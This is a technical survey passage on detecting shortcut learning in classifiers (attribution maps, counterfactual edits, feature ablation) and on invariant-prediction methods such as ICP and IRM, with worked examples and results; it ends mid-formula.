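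Delzer and Bender also made artificial pictures of a small square on a plain background. The label depended on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness matched it in 98 percent of the training pictures. These two brightnesses describe a picture almost completely, so the researchers could make pictures with every combination of them and plot the network's answers. The answers changed with the background's brightness but hardly at all with the square's.

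Real photographs don't come in such a grid, and the informative groups may be tiny. In the tissue data, each of the two rare combinations had only two held-out images. The network got both images of one combination wrong and both of the other right. But if it did nearly as well on the common combinations in the larger test as it had before, it got only about one in ten images right for each rare combination. A developer who checked accuracy by group on the held-out images would then have wrongly trusted the network on the second combination.

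When the data contain no conflicting cases, researchers construct them, as with the cat in elephant skin and the overlapping sentences in HANS. These cases give direct evidence of how a model behaves, but only for cues the tester thought of.

### Maps of what influenced the output

An attribution map doesn't require a suspect. It gives every part of an input a score for how much that part contributed to the output, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the picture. In one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, the scores of all the pixels add up to the output, so that $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. The calculation runs backwards from the output. Each unit $j$ in the network passes its score back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

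$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied such maps to two classifiers with excellent test accuracy on a set of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) When a neural network recognised a horse, its map highlighted the horse and rider. The map for an older type of model (a Fisher vector classifier) highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model became much less confident, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

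Studying thousands of maps one at a time is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, which clusters similar maps. For the older model's horse pictures, it found four clusters: one for horses with riders, one for hurdles and other riding scenery, and two for the tag, in upright and in wide pictures. It also found that the neural network had learned to use padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. They had missed this shortcut when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes by hand. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the same kind of clustering to brain scans.

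SpRAy is less dependable when the cue is subtle and exceptions are rare. Delzer and Bender tried it on nine datasets with known cues and got no usable groups for four of them. In a set of faces where a bold watermark usually went with a smile, it grouped 30 pictures as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20 percent of them had the watermark. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on plots, knowing which cue to look for. For the tissue images, the maps clustered by a black bar across some of the pictures instead of by tint. The bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so it may have been a second, unintended shortcut.

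It is harder to tell which cue a model is using without already knowing the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class as a cue. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to inputs the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a model defective if more than 85 percent switched and normal if fewer than 10 percent did.

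They then tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, scores for how strongly the output responds to a user-supplied concept, and lists of the most influential training examples. Maps and concept scores could reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who knew to look for them, but both were poor at revealing the blur. The maps also often highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it.

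In one experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Those who had heard nothing about possible cues gave the defective model a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanations and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. Even among people who knew about the cues, only those who saw concept scores rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

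*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all. The figures from Adebayo and colleagues are consistent with this. Even on hand X-rays without the tag that served as the cue, three of the four mapping methods gave maps for the defective model that only weakly resembled the normal model's (similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical). But a developer with only one model has no normal model to compare it with.

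### Changing only the suspected cue

Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari changed one thing and left the rest of the picture alone, which makes it stronger evidence than the map that prompted it. In general, one takes an input $x$ that contains the cue and makes a copy $x'$ that lacks it but should still get the same label. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label $y$ that usually goes with the cue, the effect of removing the cue is

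$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

averaged over many inputs.

Suppose a model gives "cow" a probability of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.98 for four pictures of cows on grass. When someone replaces the grass with sand, the probabilities fall to 0.45, 0.80, 0.57 and 0.78, an average drop of 0.30. With the grass restored and each cow replaced by a camel, the average probability of "cow" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, a drop of 0.10. On these pictures, changing the ground has three times the effect of changing the animal. A careful tester would also replace the grass with different grass, to check whether the editing itself changes the probabilities.

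Someone still has to think of the cue, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to do this. The model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that are associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset on which BERT had learned to rely on word overlap, the pipeline reduced 625 proposed patterns to 10.

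A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it, so the pipeline next checks whether the model still predicts the usual label too often on pairs that contain the pattern but have a different label. Then GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, a second language model checks the rewrites, and the pipeline measures $\Delta p$. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

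BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, depended on six. When rewriting left two sentences with at most two words in common, the predicted probability that one followed from the other fell by 15.0 points on average. Removing negation from the second sentence lowered the predicted probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

Neither model met the criteria for the pattern with the strongest correlation, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model might not use even a strong correlation. This is true in general, but the result is weak evidence for it. The average shift was −7.4 points, almost as large as for negation, and only about 1 percent of contradictions contained the pattern, so there may have been too few examples for a clear result.

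As a control, they tried film reviews, where words such as "superb" and "stupid" predict the label well. Removing such words moved BERT's output by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested met the criteria. BERT may still use these words, since a rewrite that keeps a review favorable probably replaces "superb" with other praise. The result is better evidence that rewriting does not by itself disturb the model.

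On a collection of online comments, all ten patterns met the criteria. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points in one run. The pipeline often removed several patterns at once, so this is an upper limit on what the insults alone contributed. BERT clearly relies on insults, but many people would say that insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a large $\Delta p$ isn't enough to determine whether a cue is superficial.

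Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, start with edits that don't assume any particular cue. They divide a sound clip into slices of a tenth of a second, mask different combinations of slices, and estimate from the classifier's outputs how much each slice matters. They keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts. They count a concept if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

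To test the pipeline, they chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. In each pair, the first sound was the target and the second was the cue. They trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the cue and another on target clips without it, then tested both on clips with and without the cue. The table gives recall in percent, averaged over the target class and everything else.

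| Target and cue | Trained with cue: tested with / without | Trained without cue: tested with / without | Cue-related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3 / 86.8 | 80.1 / 89.9 | "Laughter" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1 / 79.7 | 82.1 / 85.6 | None |
| Bird, wind | 88.9 / 71.3 | 84.5 / 76.2 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7 / 76.7 | 81.3 / 80.7 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7 / 57.9 | 82.9 / 82.9 | "Speaking" |

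Four of the classifiers trained with a cue did significantly worse without it, so Bolaños and colleagues counted those four cues as learned shortcuts. The pipeline clearly identified three. For the fourth, wind, it gave only "continuous sound", which a person would have to trace back to the recordings. It never reported a planted cue for a classifier that hadn't learned it.

The evidence for the wind shortcut is weaker than for the others. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and even the classifier trained without wind did 8 points better on the windy ones. So nearly half of the other classifier's 18-point drop may come from the clips without wind being harder.

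The count of false alarms also covers only the planted cues. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the pipeline reported "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues traced the beep to music that the silencing had cut short, and the explosion to audio models that misidentified applause. Someone who didn't know which cues to expect would have had to investigate both.

### Editing features inside the model

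Researchers can also leave the input alone and change what the network computes from it. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features at a time, many of which people can interpret. The effect of a feature $a$ on some measure $m$ of the output is

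$$\mathrm{IE}(a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a=0)$ means setting the feature to zero and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. Doing this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

One test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so no labeled example could separate profession from gender. On a balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9 percent of the time and their gender 87.4 percent of the time. Its worst-group accuracy on profession was 24.4 percent.

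Marks and colleagues found 67 features that mattered to the classifier's answers. They read texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted language associated with women. Setting these to zero raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0 percent. Further training on the same biased data then raised it to 89.0 percent, close to the 91.9 percent of a classifier trained on balanced data.

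This result is impressive because the biased labels alone could not have revealed the shortcut. But the language model had only 70 million parameters, and the autoencoders missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in its internal activity, where a cue could remain hidden. Marks and colleagues had also planted the gender cue themselves, so they knew what to look for when they judged the features, unlike the participants who had to assess a dog classifier without warning.

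Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about a model's internals need causal evidence to generalise. They distinguish three levels of evidence. At the first level, if a simple classifier can predict gender from a network's activity, then gender correlates with that activity, but the network may not use it. At the second, if setting some features to zero changes the answers on a set of biographies, those features influence the answers under the conditions tested. Gender may still reach the output by another route, and the same edit may not work on other texts. The third level concerns what would have happened in a particular case, and requires a model of what stays fixed when the feature changes.

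Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure is rough because they judged a claim's strength largely from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. Advocates of a more pragmatic approach would judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over only if the task rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere, a point that applies especially to shortcuts.

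For most purposes, evidence from the middle level is enough to detect a shortcut. To test whether a classifier relies on grass, a developer can change the grass in many photographs and measure the average effect on the classifier's output, as long as the photographs resemble those it will be used on.

### Cues that nobody can separate from the label

SpRAy could isolate the source tag because only about a fifth of the horse pictures had one, so their heatmaps differed from the rest. The biography data had no exceptions, but people could recognise gendered language. A cue may offer neither advantage. Suppose every available X-ray of a certain early tumour comes from one machine, which leaves a faint pattern over the whole image. There are no exceptions on which to measure accuracy, and a heatmap spread over the whole image might look unremarkable. Nobody thinks to remove the pattern because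 it has no name.

If the pictures were of cows, a tester could replace the animal and leave everything else in place. If the answer stayed the same, something other than the animal must be deciding it, and the tester could learn this without knowing what that other cue was. But the tester has to know what to replace, and doctors may not know what some early tumours look like on an X-ray. A network that relied on a pattern produced by the X-ray machine would then seem reliable until a patient with such a tumour went to a hospital with a different machine.

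## Can comparing environments separate causes from surface cues?

X-rays from a second hospital might separate the early tumour from the pattern that the X-ray machine leaves. If that hospital uses the same machine for only some of its tumour patients, the pattern predicts a tumour less reliably there, while the tumour still casts the same shadow. A cue whose reliability changes between environments is probably a surface cue, and a training method can respond to the change even if nobody has named the cue.

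Mixing data from different environments removes the evidence of which correlations vary between them. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that 80 percent of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90 percent of those in another. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass depends on where the pictures were taken. In an equal mixture of the two collections the figure is 85 percent, and the link looks as reliable as any other correlation. Developers often mix data in this way. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike but discards the information about which features stay predictive from writer to writer.

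### Testing every set of variables

The economist Trygve Haavelmo recognised in the 1940s that a variable keeps its relation to its direct causes when other parts of a system change. According to Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), the reverse step, inferring a cause from a stable relation, received little attention until much later.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned that reverse step into a method. They start with a list of measured variables, a target $Y$ and data from several environments $e$. They assume that some set $S^*$ of the variables satisfies

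$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

where the function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the variables in $S^*$. The other variables may change in any way, but nobody may intervene on $Y$ itself. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if no hidden variable influences both them and $Y$.

The method, invariant causal prediction, goes through every subset $S$ of the variables and tests whether the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in all environments. It then reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passes:

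$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ passes}} S$$

If each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof is short. The set $S^*$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the method often identifies no causes. With a single environment, the empty set passes, so no variable belongs to every passing set. Adding environments can expand the set of identifiable causes but never shrink it. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, unlimited data would reveal all the direct causes if, for example, there were a suitable separate experiment on each variable other than $Y$. For some causal structures, a single intervention on the right cause is enough.

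The researchers tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 normal samples as one environment and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene as the other. To check a claim that gene A affects gene B, they used the strain without gene A, which they had held back, and counted the claim as correct if B's activity there was extreme compared with normal yeast. Six of the eight claims they could check were correct, whereas random guessing would be right about 9 percent of the time. Each competing method got at most two of its top eight claims right. But eight claims are few, and the result depended on the settings. When the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, 9 of 21 claims were correct.

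Environments can also come from observational data. Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American school pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, and asked what influenced whether they later earned a degree. Of 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two variables had a clear effect across all of those sets: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree. Such a split is legitimate only if the variable used for it isn't an effect of the target. Splitting the pupils by their later income would break this rule, because earning a degree can affect income.

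### What passes besides the causes

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, works out exactly which sets pass when the environments differ enough. They are the sets that contain every direct cause of $Y$ and none of its effects, direct or indirect:

$$\{S : \mathrm{PA}(Y) \subseteq S,\; S \cap \mathrm{DE}(Y) = \emptyset\}$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}(Y)$ stands for the direct causes of $Y$ and $\mathrm{DE}(Y)$ for its effects. Stability doesn't single out the direct causes, because adding an irrelevant variable to them gives another set that passes the stability test. The direct causes are the smallest set that passes.

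For environments to "differ enough", any set of variables that includes an effect of $Y$ must give different predictions in at least two of them, and so must any set that leaves out a direct cause. The chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs is an effect of the diagnosis. If every training hospital drains the same share of collapsed lungs before the X-ray, a set that includes the drain may give the same predictions at all of them. Adding a hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment would make the predictions differ.

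Some effects of the label also pass the comparison between environments, which can be useful for an image classifier. If the label records an animal's species, the animal's shape is an effect of the label, so a method that kept only causes would discard it. Shape passes if cows are equally common in every environment and species affects shape in the same way in each. Even if cows are rarer in one environment, shape comes close to passing as long as it identifies the animal almost without error. Comparing environments therefore finds stable predictors, and whether these are causes depends on what varied between the environments.

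Patel found that two natural test designs, meant to reject a stable set 5 percent of the time, did so 49 and 100 percent of the time. The number of subsets to test also doubles with every added variable, so for the yeast data Peters and colleagues first picked ten candidate causes per gene and then tested sets of at most three. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether a non-trivial stable set exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear predictors, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP. Researchers are still looking for methods that are fast enough in ordinary cases, and *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) mentions several, including a Bayesian one that switches variables on and off.

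### One cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example to show why ordinary training prefers the wrong variable. In it, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2$$

The noise terms $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $s$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and $N_2$ always has variance 1. (The paper's notation is loose here. It introduces 10 and 20 as values of $\sigma^2$ but later treats them as values of $\sigma$. In what follows they are variances.)

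Suppose someone predicts $Y$ by a weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$. As an estimate of $Y$, $X_1$ is off by noise of variance $s$ and $X_2$ by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each in inverse proportion to its noise, which gives

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{s+1}X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1}X_2$$

Using $X_2$ alone, the best weight is $s/(s+\tfrac{1}{2})$. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight in both environments.

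| Variables used | Best weights when $s = 10$ | Best weights when $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |

ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives $X_1$ a weight of 1/16 and $X_2$ a weight of 15/16. The resulting rule has a mean squared error of 0.92 in one environment and 0.96 in the other. The stable rule, which uses only $X_1$, does much worse on this data, with errors of 10 and 20. But in a new environment where $s$ is 0.1, the stable rule's error is only 0.1, while the ERM rule's is 0.88. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million, the ERM rule predicts that $Y$ is near 937,500, while the stable rule's prediction does not change.

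Other ways of using the two environments also fail here. Minimising the error in whichever environment is worse amounts to reweighting the environments, and every such reweighting gives $X_2$ a weight between 0.91 and 0.95. Selecting features that have the same distribution in both environments would discard the cause, $X_1$, because its variance doubles from one to the other. Invariant causal prediction would identify no causes, because it requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment, and the variance of that noise also changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the average of $Y$ for given features stay the same across environments.

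The example also shows why people thought that equal treatment across environments would reveal causes. Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contain every environment that someone could produce by changing the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ or, within limits, the noise in $Y$. The aim is a rule $f$ with the smallest worst-case error:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

where $R^e(f)$ is the average error of $f$ in environment $e$. Any linear rule that gives $X_2$ some weight can be made arbitrarily wrong by moving $X_2$ far enough. So can any rule that gives $X_1$ a weight other than 1. The only linear rule left is $\hat{Y} = X_1$, which is also the causal one. Bühlmann describes the same connection for linear models in general: the weights that minimise the worst-case error over all changes that leave the equation for $Y$ alone are the causal weights.

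The argument depends on allowing changes of any size. Someone who knew that $s$ would stay between 10 and 20 and that nobody would intervene on $X_2$ should use $X_2$, whether or not it is an effect.

### Learning the features instead of listing them

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, and a photograph supplies only pixels. No single pixel stands for the cow or the grass. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore split the predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into an answer. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for the pair that solves

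$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

The sum is the ordinary training error. The constraint requires that, given the features, the same classifier be the best possible in every environment. Suppose $\Phi$ keeps only the color of the ground. Green is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other, so no single $w$ gives the best probabilities in both, and the constraint rules this $\Phi$ out. For the usual error measures, the constraint amounts to requiring that the average label for given features be the same in every environment where those features occur.

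### From the objective to a usable algorithm

As it stands, the objective is a two-level problem. To check a single candidate $\Phi$, a computer has to train the best classifier for each environment, and it would have to do this again after every small change to $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty $D$ that measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in environment $e$:

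$$\sum_e \Big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

For a linear classifier and squared error, the best classifier for an environment has a known formula:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi\Phi^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi Y\big]$$

The obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and $w^e_\Phi$, can steer training away from the right answer. In the example with one cause and one effect, take the features $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the second feature. The number $c$ scales $X_2$, so the right choice is $c = 0$. With $s = 10$, the penalty is about 1.7 when $c = 1$ and rises to about 83 when $c = 0.1$, because the best classifier compensates for the smaller feature with a much larger weight. The penalty falls to zero only at $c = 0$ itself. Training takes small steps that lower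 the penalty, so it would move $c$ away from 0.

Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse and gives a better penalty:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi\Phi^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi Y\big] \Big\|^2$$

It is still zero exactly when $w$ is the best classifier, but in the same example it equals $s^2c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does.

One loophole remains. Halving every feature and doubling $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts $D_{\text{lin}}$ to a quarter, so training could make the penalty as small as it liked without becoming any more stable. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$. This costs nothing, because $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling. For linear predictors they prove that $w$ can even be the single number 1, in which case $\Phi$ gives the prediction directly and $w$ is only a dummy. With squared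 error, up to a constant factor, the expression inside the penalty is then the gradient of the error with respect to that dummy. Since other error measures have a gradient too, the final version, IRMv1, uses it for all of them:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment $e$. If it would, the predictor isn't making the best use of its features in that environment, and the penalty is positive. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is ERM.

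The example shows how this works. For a predictor $\Phi = aX_1 + bX_2$ and half the squared error, the gradient in an environment with variance $s$ is

$$s\,\big[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\big] + b^2$$

For the ERM rule this is $+0.29$ when $s = 10$ and $-0.29$ when $s = 20$, so the predictions are slightly too large in one environment and slightly too small in the other. ERM stops at this rule because the two errors cancel in pooled data, but their squares do not cancel. For the expression to be zero at both values of $s$, the part in brackets and $b^2$ must each be zero, which leaves $b = 0$ and $a$ equal to 0 or 1. A predictor with $a = 0$ always predicts zero, and the ordinary error term steers training toward $a = 1$, the causal rule.

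The causal rule has more than ten times the training error of the ERM rule, so training will favor it only if the penalty is weighted much more heavily than the error. In their sample code for a version of this example, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the training error by 0.00001.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, avoid the two-level problem in another way. They treat training as a game in which each environment has its own classifier and all the classifiers together make the prediction. Training stops at a Nash equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone would not reduce the error in its environment. They prove that these equilibria correspond to the invariant predictors, even for nonlinear models. In their experiments, the game matched or beat the original method's accuracy, and the results varied much less.

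### Colored digits

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST. They gave each handwritten digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped a random quarter of the labels. A digit's shape therefore predicts its final label 75 percent of the time. They then colored each digit red or green according to its final label, with some exceptions. Color predicts the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test environment. As in the smaller example, the digit influences the label, and the label influences the color.

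| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on pictures without color | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

A rule based only on color would score 85 percent in training and 10 percent in the test, so the ERM network had learned something close to that rule. Its training accuracy above 85 percent suggests that it had also memorized some examples. IRMv1 scored nearly 17 points lower than ERM in training but about 50 points higher in the test. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network given no color information, although no one had specified that color was the problem.

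In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the task to two inputs, one for the digit's class and one for its color, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. With squared error, the best ERM predictor outputs 0.89 when both inputs are $+1$. When the digit is $+1$ and the color is $-1$, it outputs $-0.31$, which has the same sign as the color. The IRM predictor outputs 0.5 or $-0.5$ depending only on the digit. When the color is wrong 90 percent of the time, the ERM predictor's loss is 0.985 and the IRM predictor's is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for always outputting zero.

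The comparison on real pictures favored IRMv1 in one respect. Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and chose those with the highest minimum accuracy across all the environments, including the test one. They did not do this for ERM. A developer could not choose settings this way for an unknown hospital, because they would have no test data from it. According to *Fishr* (2021), the search for IRMv1's settings covered 50 trials and selected a penalty weight of about 91,257, switched on after 190 training steps.

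When Kamath and colleagues reran the task with squared error and 100 random settings, IRMv1 still did much better than ERM in the test. But selecting an IRMv1 network by the training data alone would have given them one that did notably worse than always answering zero. The experiment shows that IRMv1 can find the stable feature, but it doesn't show that a developer would know when IRMv1 had found it.

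### The original guarantee

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that stability in the training environments can carry over to all environments. They assume that the data have the form

$$Y^e = \gamma \cdot Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The latent variables $Z_1$ have a fixed linear relation to the label. The latent variables $Z_2$ can be anything else, including effects of the label. A matrix $S$ mixes both into the $d$ numbers that the model receives as input. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ must have mean zero and be independent of $Z_1$, and some linear function of the input must recover $Z_1$.

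The training environments must also differ from one another in enough directions, a condition called linear general position. Two random halves of one dataset don't meet it, because they have the same distribution. If the representation keeps $r$ independent directions of the input, the number of training environments must satisfy

$$|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}| > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

Under these assumptions, a linear predictor that satisfies the constraint in all the training environments is invariant in every environment. Roughly, each new environment rules out one way an unstable predictor could satisfy the constraint. With 100 inputs, a representation that keeps 50 directions requires more than 52 environments, and one that keeps a single direction requires more than 199.

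Unlike the identification theorem for invariant causal prediction, this result doesn't assume Gaussian data, particular kinds of intervention, or a causal graph over the observed variables. In simulations with 20 inputs and only three training environments, IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction. Some of these simulations had scrambled inputs or a hidden common cause.

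The theorem doesn't cover Colored MNIST. Kamath and colleagues point out that randomly flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise to it, and the networks in that experiment were not linear. Arjovsky and colleagues tried and failed to prove a similar result for nonlinear models. They also left open whether IRMv1 might allow predictors that the full objective would rule out, and Kamath and colleagues later found cases where it does. In a 2022 note, Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", but that it was too early to give up.

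## When does the search for invariant or causal features fail?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for invariant risk minimization (IRM), but it does not cover training with fewer environments than it requires, or with a neural network. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines both cases, and its results are mostly discouraging. In later experiments on photographs and tables of personal data, the special methods also had little advantage over ordinary training (ERM), although many of those datasets may lack the kind of unstable cue that the methods are meant to remove.

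### Too few environments

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two groups of features. The invariant features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way everywhere. The environmental features $z_e$ also carry information about the label, but their relation to it depends on the environment $e$:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

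Each feature varies around an average that changes sign with the label. The averages $\mu_c$ and the noise level $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The function $f$ mixes the features into the input $x$ without losing information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the method, not a shortage of examples.

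When $f$ is linear, IRM's success depends on whether the number of training environments, $E$, exceeds the number of environmental features, $d_e$. If $E > d_e$, every useful linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the averages $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint. That predictor has lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over the invariant one.

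Two environmental features can each fail a test for invariance even though their sum passes. Suppose the features are the greenness of the ground, $g$, and the brightness of the sky, $b$, each with independent noise of variance 1. In one country, $g$ averages $3y$ and $b$ averages $y$, where $y$ is the label. In the other, the averages are swapped. Each feature fails alone because its link with the label differs between the countries. But $g + b$ averages $4y$ with a variance of 2 in both countries, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both.

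If the animal's shape is a single feature with average $y$ and variance 1, a rule based on shape is right 84 percent of the time. A rule based on $g + b$ ignores the animal but is right 99.8 percent of the time in training. In a third country where the averages are $-3y$ and $-y$, that rule is right 0.2 percent of the time.

Each environment adds one equation that the weights on the environmental features must satisfy. With one environmental feature per environment, there are just enough weights to satisfy them all. Only multiples of $g + b$ pass in the first two countries, and $g + b$ averages $-4y$ in the third, so training on the third country as well would have ruled out every combination of $g$ and $b$.

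Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than environments. If so, a developer with X-rays from five hospitals would be well below the threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough, as $g + b$ does in the example.

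### Invariant only near the training data

For a nonlinear model, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that follows two different rules. It uses only invariant features on inputs whose environmental features lie close to those of a training environment. Everywhere else it uses the ERM rule. The share of training inputs that get the ERM rule is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

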